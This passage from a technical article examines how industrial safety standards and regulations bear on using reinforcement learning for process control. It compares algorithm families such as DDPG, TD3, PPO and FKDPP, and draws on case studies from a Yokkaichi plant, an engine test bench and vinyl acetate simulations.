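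The guidance is stricter on human oversight than practice at Yokkaichi, where the policy moves two valves without approval for each command, but its word "limit" leaves room for such a system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that when AI acts directly on a plant, problems may escalate before operators notice. It suggests using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to prompt a person to step in. It is stricter about safety decisions, which it says AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make.

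The Machinery Regulation's section on ergonomics also includes "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which matters to designers who rely on a person to watch the policy. Bainbridge warned about the same task. The regulation also restricts learning after delivery by prohibiting changes to a machine's settings, even during a learning phase, where they could create a hazard. Trying random controller gains on a running tank would break this rule if some of the gains made the level run away and no independent protection stopped it.

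### Whether any text requires determinism

None of these texts requires a deterministic controller. The software part of IEC 61508 comes closest. It lists predictable behaviour among the properties of a sound software design and recommends designs with a guaranteed maximum response time. A stochastic policy can guarantee a maximum response time, because drawing a random number takes a known time. If its noise is truncated, the range of its commands is predictable, although the exact command is not. An assessor would have to decide whether that is predictable enough for the given function.

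"Traceability" means something different in the standards than in most research on learned policies. In IEC 61508, it is the documented link from each safety requirement to the design, the code and the test that covers it. A stochastic policy with complete documents could therefore be traceable in this sense, while a deterministic network with no written requirements would not be. The third edition clarifies the traceability requirements, according to the IEC page on its hardware part.

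The other texts also leave room for randomness. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A policy can do this on average without repeating individual commands. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance says developers usually build randomness into language models, but it doesn't tell owners to remove it. It does warn that decisions that are hard to trace or explain can complicate an audit.

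Montenegro and colleagues' premise that plant operators often want deterministic controllers therefore rests on engineering and cost. These rules support it only indirectly, because the evidence they require is cheaper to produce for a deterministic policy.

### Four years of evidence against SIL 1

The Yokkaichi policy has run for about four years without a model-related problem, or about 35,000 hours. Under the 3/p rule for failure-free trials, this supports a failure rate no lower than

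3 / 35,000 ≈ 9 per 100,000 hours

with 95% confidence. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than 1 dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for a function in continuous use. The record is therefore almost nine times too short. The policy may be much more reliable than this, but four years cannot show it. Reaching the edge of SIL 1 would take 34 years without a failure, and each higher level would take ten times as long.

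Pooling operating hours from several plants would help only if the plants were alike. Nine identical columns with the same policy could collect the required hours in about four years, but real columns differ in equipment, feed and weather, and usually in policy. The operating record also comes mostly from normal operation, whereas a safety function has to work in an emergency.

For a safety function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 requires about 30 successes in a row, which would take about 30 years at one emergency a year. Engineers can test a simple trip faster by regularly feeding a false high reading to the sensor input and checking that the shut-off valve closes. This works because a trip with one sensor and one threshold has only one condition to test. A policy that responds to twenty readings can face a vast number of different emergencies, and success in one may be weak evidence of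 success in another.

For a small policy such as the tank rule, a proof could support a safety claim that running hours could not. A learned safety function may sometimes be the only practical option. For example, a network that reads camera images can recognise a person walking towards a robot, which a pressure switch cannot do. Class II and the EU's third-party assessments will matter most in such cases.

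A conventional trip is usually enough to protect a tank or a distillation column, so designers have little reason to put the policy inside the safety function. Keeping it outside requires a separate sensor, logic and valve, but a hazardous plant already has most of these. The separation makes the policy much easier to change. If engineers retrain a policy that performs a safety function, IEC 61508 requires them to analyse the effect of the change and repeat the affected checks. Retraining a policy that only controls the plant leaves the trip unchanged, so they mainly have to show that the new version will not activate the trip more often than the hazard analysis assumed.

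## How safety requirements narrow the choice of learning algorithm

None of these standards and laws names a learning algorithm. A plant's requirements still rule many algorithms out, because algorithms differ in how they explore, how much data they need and what kind of policy they produce. Six questions, asked in this order, do most of the narrowing:

1. Does the plant need a learned policy, or would PID or MPC do the job?
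2. May the learner explore on the plant itself?
3. How many trials can it have?
4. Must the deployed policy be deterministic?
5. Does the limit apply to an expected cost, hold with a stated probability, or allow no exceptions?
6. Does anyone have to read the policy or prove something about it?

### Plants that don't need learning

The tank does not need a learned policy. An integral term removes its 2.5-point offset, and a short calculation gives the best gain if the cost is quadratic. The same is true of many industrial loops. *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023), a talk at a chemical engineering congress, judged deep reinforcement learning against five requirements: a controller should be intelligent, consistent, offset-free, nominally stable and flexible. It concluded that the technology is unlikely to replace PID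 or MPC, and that more promising uses are tuning those controllers, advising operators during upsets and managing plant-wide disturbances such as the change from day to night.

The policy at Yokkaichi is consistent with this judgement, because PID and more advanced control had already failed on the two valves it controls. Yokogawa's staff describe their algorithm as a complement to PID.

A harder objection is that developers usually train a policy in a simulator, which is itself a model they could give to an MPC controller instead. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, answer that no model describes the plant perfectly. The versions of MPC that allow for uncertainty need a formula for how errors spread through the model, and a nonlinear plant may not have one. A learner only has to run the simulator many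 times with different errors. It can also use a model with sudden jumps, such as those caused by a pump switching on and off. This argument is good for a batch reactor with poorly known chemistry but weak for a plant that is nearly linear near its set-point.

### Exploration and the supply of trials

Simulated robot tasks commonly give a learner a million steps. A column with one decision every 15 minutes would take more than 28 years to provide that many, and much of the early exploration would be close to random. Training from scratch on the real plant is therefore impractical for most process plants. Mowbray and colleagues consider simulated training absolutely necessary because of the cost of real data and the risk.

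The number of trials still matters in a simulator if each run is slow. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) compares the data needs of three groups of methods. Policy optimisation needs the most data because it discards its data after each update. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the best-known example, makes several passes over each batch before discarding it and limits how much those passes can change the policy. Actor-critic methods need less data because they also learn Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. Value-based methods such as Q-learning generally need the least. They learn Q for the best policy, choose the action with the highest value, and can reuse old data.

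Model-based learning also saves real data, by fitting a model to it and training the policy on the model. However, the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Mowbray and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. They use this uncertainty to widen the safety margin and to lower the reward in regions with little data. Suppose the model predicts that a command will take the tank to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A margin of two standard deviations reaches 4.8, which is acceptable. If the standard deviation were 0.6, the margin would reach 5.4 and the policy would have to choose a lower command.

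### Deterministic policy gradients

If the deployed policy must be deterministic, a developer can train one directly. The deterministic policy gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇_θ π_θ(s) × ∇_a Q(s, a) ], evaluated at a = π_θ(s)

The first factor is how the command changes with the policy's parameters θ, and the second is how the return changes with the command. For the tank policy u = −K h, the first factor is −h. With a reward of −h², no disturbances, no discounting and K = 0.15, the action value is

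Q(h, u) = −h² − (0.95 h + u)² / 0.36

At a level of 4, the policy commands −0.6 and Q changes by −17.8 for each extra unit of command. Multiplying by −4, the change in command per unit of gain, gives +71, so a higher gain is better. The formula needs no random actions, but the learner has to estimate Q from data.

That estimate requires commands that differ from the policy's own, which noise provides. If every recorded command equals −0.15 h, the function −2.78 h² fits the data perfectly. It does not depend on the command, so its slope is zero and the gain never changes. Adding any multiple of (u + 0.15 h) fits just as well and can give any slope. Luo and colleagues' first cooling model, which learned to ignore actions, had the same problem.

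DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) uses two neural networks, a critic that estimates Q and an actor that outputs the command. It adds noise to the actor's commands during training, stores every step in a memory, and trains both networks on random samples from it. Slowly changing copies of the networks supply the critic's training targets, so the targets don't shift abruptly with each update.

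DDPG is sensitive to its settings because the actor is trained to choose the commands the critic rates highest, even when those ratings are wrong. Suppose five commands are equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The command that looks best will on average be overrated by about 2.3, and this error enters the next round of targets. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also updates the actor less often, and it adds a little noise to the commands used in the targets so that a narrow false peak in the critics' estimates has less influence. The developer still has to choose the exploration noise, the learning rates and the scale of the reward. Deterministic policies can also be jerky. In Mysore and colleagues' tests, DDPG and TD3 produced the jerkiest pendulum policies.

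### DDPG on a real engine

Some machines are fast enough to learn on directly. A four-stroke engine at 1,500 revolutions a minute completes 45,000 combustion cycles an hour, more than the number of decisions the column's controller makes in a year.

Bedei and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, trained DDPG on a single-cylinder engine on a test bench. The engine used homogeneous charge compression ignition, in which compression alone ignites a premixed charge of fuel and air. This mode is efficient and clean but hard to control, because each combustion affects the next and varies at random. One bad command can cause a rapid pressure rise that damages the engine, or make it misfire and stop. The team did not know the safe limits in advance and had to find them by experiment.

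Their safety monitor used the k-nearest-neighbour method, which assesses a new point by the most similar points already measured. Suppose the tank's record contains three safe steps: a command of 0.3 at a level of 4.0, 0.5 at 3.8 and 0.4 at 4.2. A proposed command of 0.4 at a level of 4.0 is close to all three. A proposed command of 1.4 at the same level is more than 0.9 away from each, so a monitor of this kind would reject it as unfamiliar. The method needs no model of combustion, but it can't prove that a command is safe, since a dangerous command could lie between two safe ones.

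With the monitor in place, the policy learned to follow changes in load. Its root-mean-square error in indicated mean effective pressure, a measure of the work done per cycle, was 0.1374 bar, comparable to that of published neural-network controllers. The team then adapted the policy to use a larger share of ethanol. The study is good evidence that a learner can explore on dangerous hardware, although it used a test bench, where a failure would destroy an engine rather than a production unit.

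### Limits with a stated probability

The fifth question separates methods that otherwise look alike. C-PG limits an expected cost, while a hard constraint needs a filter or a proof. Pan and colleagues aim at the level in between, where a whole run must stay within its limits with a chosen probability. Their version of Q-learning works in four steps:

1. Simulate many runs with random variations in the plant.
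2. Label each step with its reward-to-come and with the worst violation from that step onwards.
3. Train one network to predict the return and another for each limit to predict the worst violation.
4. Choose the command with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted violation is below zero by a set margin.

Suppose a simulated tank has a level limit of 5 and successive levels of 4, 4.6, 5.3 and 4.9. The first three steps all get the label +0.3, because the level exceeds the limit by 0.3 at or after each of them. A command that looks harmless now therefore counts as bad if it leads to a violation two minutes later. After training, the method adjusts the margins until the share of simulated runs with a violation matches the target.

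The table gives the results for two simulated batch processes. The first grows cyanobacteria to make a blue pigment, and the second is a reactor whose temperature must stay below 420 kelvin and whose volume must stay below 800 litres. Output is relative to MPC.

| Controller | Pigment: batches with a violation | Pigment: output | Reactor: batches with a violation | Reactor: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
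| Q-learning with margins | 1% | 99% | 9% | 75% |
| Q-learning without margins | 82% | 101% | 44% | 95% |
| MPC | 53% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

The comparison with MPC favors Q-learning because the MPC controller used the average parameter values and had no margin for uncertainty. Without margins, Q-learning did worse than MPC on the pigment and only somewhat better on the reactor, so most of the improvement comes from the margins. Mowbray and colleagues note that such margins are common in MPC research, and an MPC controller with similar ones would be a fairer comparison.

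A 9% violation rate is also high for a temperature safety limit. With six four-hour batches a day, the reactor would violate one of its limits about every two days, so it would still need an interlock. The percentages hold only for the variations that the simulator included.

Training on the pigment process took 2,000 rounds of 100 batches. Each batch lasts ten days, so the same training on the real process would have taken about 5,500 years. Once trained, the reactor policy found a command in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for model predictive control (MPC). It finds commands with an evolutionary search that uses random numbers, so replaying a run exactly requires the random seed, even though the networks are fixed.

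### The families compared

The table sets out the main families. "Reuses data" means that the learner stores old steps and trains on them again.

| Family | Exploration | Deployed policy | Data need | Guarantees | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Random actions | Mean action | Very high | None of its own | Hard for a large network |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | Random actions, which the objective rewards | Mean action | High, reuses data | None of its own | Hard for a large network |
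| DDPG, TD3 | Noise added to actions | Deterministic | High, reuses data | None of its own | Hard, and needs a test for jerkiness |
| Parameter exploration (PGPE) | New parameters for each run | Deterministic | Grows with the number of parameters | Bound on the loss when the noise is removed | Easy with a few gains |
| Value-based | Occasional random actions | Action with the highest value | Often the lowest without a model | None of its own | Moderate with a few fixed actions, hard with a search |
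| Constrained | As in the method it extends | Random or deterministic | Higher than without constraints | Expected cost or stated probability, in simulation | No easier than the method it extends |
| Model-based | Mostly in the learned model | Random or deterministic | Lower | Depend on the model's error bounds | Engineers can test the model separately |
| Offline | None | Usually deterministic | Existing records | None outside the recorded situations | Hard without a simulator |
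| Imitation of MPC | None needed on the plant | Deterministic | Many solved MPC problems | Need a margin or a projection | Engineers can compare it with MPC |
| Bayesian tuning | A few trial settings | Fixed PID or MPC controller | A few runs | Those of the controller | Easiest |

Much of the column on guarantees matches the assessment by Schoellig and colleagues, who list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". That is a fair description of the training method, but a finished policy can still have guarantees. If PPO happened to produce the rule u = −0.15 h, the earlier proof that this rule keeps the tank within 2.5 points would still apply. The answer to the sixth question therefore depends on the form of the policy. A developer who needs a proof can use almost any of these methods to tune a rule with three gains, but will struggle with all of them if the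 policy is a network with a million parameters.

### How FKDPP works

The algorithm at Yokkaichi is FKDPP (factorial kernel dynamic policy programming). It grew out of a method for training robots with many joints, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), an interview with Karthik Gopalakrishnan of Yokogawa. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was adapted because common algorithms such as deep Q-networks need many trials, which are risky and costly on a plant, and that FKDPP reached stable control of simulated distillation in about 30 trials. Each part of its name describes one way of saving data or computation.

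**Factorial.** The algorithm splits the choice of a combined action into one choice per valve. If each of four valves can make five moves, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations but only 4 × 5 = 20 single moves. The policy becomes a product:

π(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × π₂(a₂ | s) × π₃(a₃ | s) × π₄(a₄ | s)

If a policy draws each valve's move independently during exploration, it can't choose randomly which of two valves to open without sometimes opening both. A deterministic policy can coordinate the valves because both moves depend on the same state.

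A kernel measures how similar two situations are, and the algorithm uses it to estimate values in new situations from recorded ones. Suppose the recorded values for a tank are −11.1 at a level of 2 and −44.4 at a level of 4. A simple kernel average gives −27.8 at a level of 3, where the true value is −25. Two samples are enough for a usable estimate here, whereas a neural network would usually need many more. But the computation grows quickly with the data, since 6,000 samples make 36 million pairs. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses an approximate kernel in a related algorithm to reduce this computation.

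**Dynamic policy programming.** Each update balances higher value against change from the old policy. It maximises

expected Q − (1/η) KL(π_new ‖ π_old)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between two probability distributions and η sets how far the policy may move. For a single state, the solution is

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) × exp(η Q(a))

Suppose a valve can move by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points, all equally likely at first, and early data give estimated values of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 for these moves. Ordinary Q-learning would now treat "no move" as the best choice. With η = 0.5, this update raises its probability only from 20% to 34%. If the next four batches of data give the same estimates, the probability reaches 85%. If the first estimate was wrong by chance, later data can correct it before the policy strongly favours that move. After training, an operator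 can run the policy deterministically by always choosing the most probable move.

### Thirty trials on three water tanks

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) reports tests of KDPP, the version without the factorial part, on real equipment. Water flowed through three tanks in series, and the policy moved the valve above the first to hold the water level in the last at 30%. Every two seconds, the policy chose one of the five valve moves in the example above. Each trial began with the last tank empty and lasted 200 moves. Thirty trials took about four hours, and the team repeated the whole training ten times.

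| Controller | Time to settle | Average level after settling |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 208 seconds | 29.96% |
| KDPP, readings taken once per move | Did not settle reliably | 26.56 ± 11.95% |
| KDPP, readings taken four times per move | 82 seconds | 31.36 ± 1.49% |

The better policy opened the valve fully and began closing it before the level reached the target, so it hardly overshot. It was much faster than PID but less accurate, with an average error of 1.36 points compared with 0.04 for PID. Offset-free control was one of the practitioner's five requirements, and PID met it better. The PID settings came from a standard tuning rule that tends to cause overshoot, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed.

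In the middle row, the algorithm, the tanks and the number of trials were the same and only the number of readings per move differed, yet the policy failed. The figure of 30 trials leaves out the attempts needed to find settings that work. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* says that this trial and error takes up a large part of the time needed to set up a learner. It proposes a related method in which the policy keeps improving even with poorly chosen parameters.

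### The vinyl acetate simulations

Before Yokkaichi, the main test was a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. The plant has eight sections, from the raw material feed to the final separation. Recycled material links them, so the effects of a change in one section later return to it through another.

The first result appeared in *プラントの自動最適化運転に活用可能な強化学習技術を開発* (2018), an announcement by Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST). FKDPP controlled four interacting valves in the distillation section at once. The announcement calls the result far better than existing control systems or manual operation but gives no production figures. Two years later, Zhu and colleagues reported that their related algorithm learned a stable policy without any knowledge of the process model, raised production, and performed comparably to an advanced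 model-based controller. This claim is more modest than the 2018 one, and more useful to a plant owner, because it compares learning with a strong alternative. It also suggests that an owner who already has a good model might gain little from learning.

A different group made the problem much smaller in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019), where the task was to recover from a change in ethylene feed pressure. Reasoning from a knowledge base about the plant, the team chose to adjust only the set-point of one PID controller. PPO then learned to choose that set-point from seven sensor readings. An algorithm that uses data inefficiently can be good enough when it has only one command to learn and a PID loop carries out that command.

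Learning speed also has little effect on the length of a project. Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing that deploying FKDPP typically takes one to two years, most of it spent making sure the system is safe. Donepudi and colleagues put a conventional advanced control project at seven to eight months. By Yokogawa's own figures, FKDPP therefore takes longer to install than the conventional technology it complements, even though it learns in 30 trials. Yokogawa states on a product page that its training service does not guarantee the best control model.

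### Whether a filter makes the choice secondary

For hard limits, the choice of algorithm matters little, because a developer can put the same safety filter behind any policy. FKDPP has no hard guarantee of its own, and at Yokkaichi the protection came from rule-based limits and interlocks that would have worked equally well around a PPO policy.

Pan and colleagues object that filters need a model of the plant, which removes some of the appeal of learning without one. How much this matters depends on how good the model has to be. The tank's barrier filter needs only the factor 0.95, the effect of the valve and a bound on disturbances. Such a model may be easy to get even when one accurate enough to optimise production is not. For a reactor that can run away, both models may be equally hard to get.

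A filter also deals with only the fifth of the six questions, so the other five still narrow the choice of algorithm. It does not reduce the number of trials, stop a valve from jittering near the set-point or make a network readable. And a policy that keeps proposing unsafe commands performs badly behind a filter, as the robot races showed.

### An algorithm for a slow column and one for an engine

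One example is a distillation column with two valves that operators move by hand, after PID and MPC have both failed. The column holds flammable material, so nobody may explore on it. Its simulator is accurate but takes ten minutes per run. At that rate, the 200,000 runs that PGPE used on the simulated swimmer would take almost four years, while 30 runs would take five hours. An interlock guards the hard temperature limit, and operators will want to review the policy's moves before they trust it.

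A value-based method such as FKDPP fits this column best. It chooses among small fixed valve moves, which suit a slow process and limit how fast the valves can change. The developer can have the deployed policy always take the most probable move and keep a margin to the temperature limit, so that the interlock rarely has to act. If the operators can't follow the policy, VIPER can copy it into a decision tree, using the action values that the value-based method has already estimated. If the simulator were a thousand times faster, it would be better to first try PGPE on a linear rule with a dozen gains, which engineers could check by hand.

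An engine on a test bench leads to a different choice. Combustion is hard to simulate, but the engine runs through tens of thousands of cycles an hour, and its owner can accept some risk to the hardware. The fuel commands have to be more precise than a small set of fixed actions would allow. Bayesian tuning of an existing controller is worth trying first, since it takes only a few runs. If that falls short, TD3 is a reasonable choice because it reuses its data, gives a deterministic policy and should be less prone than DDPG to learning actions whose value the critic overestimates. The developer should truncate the exploration noise, penalise abrupt commands and train with a monitor like the one Bedei and colleagues used. Before the engine leaves the test bench, the developer should set the noise to zero and fix the parameters, but keep the monitor and an independent pressure cut-off.
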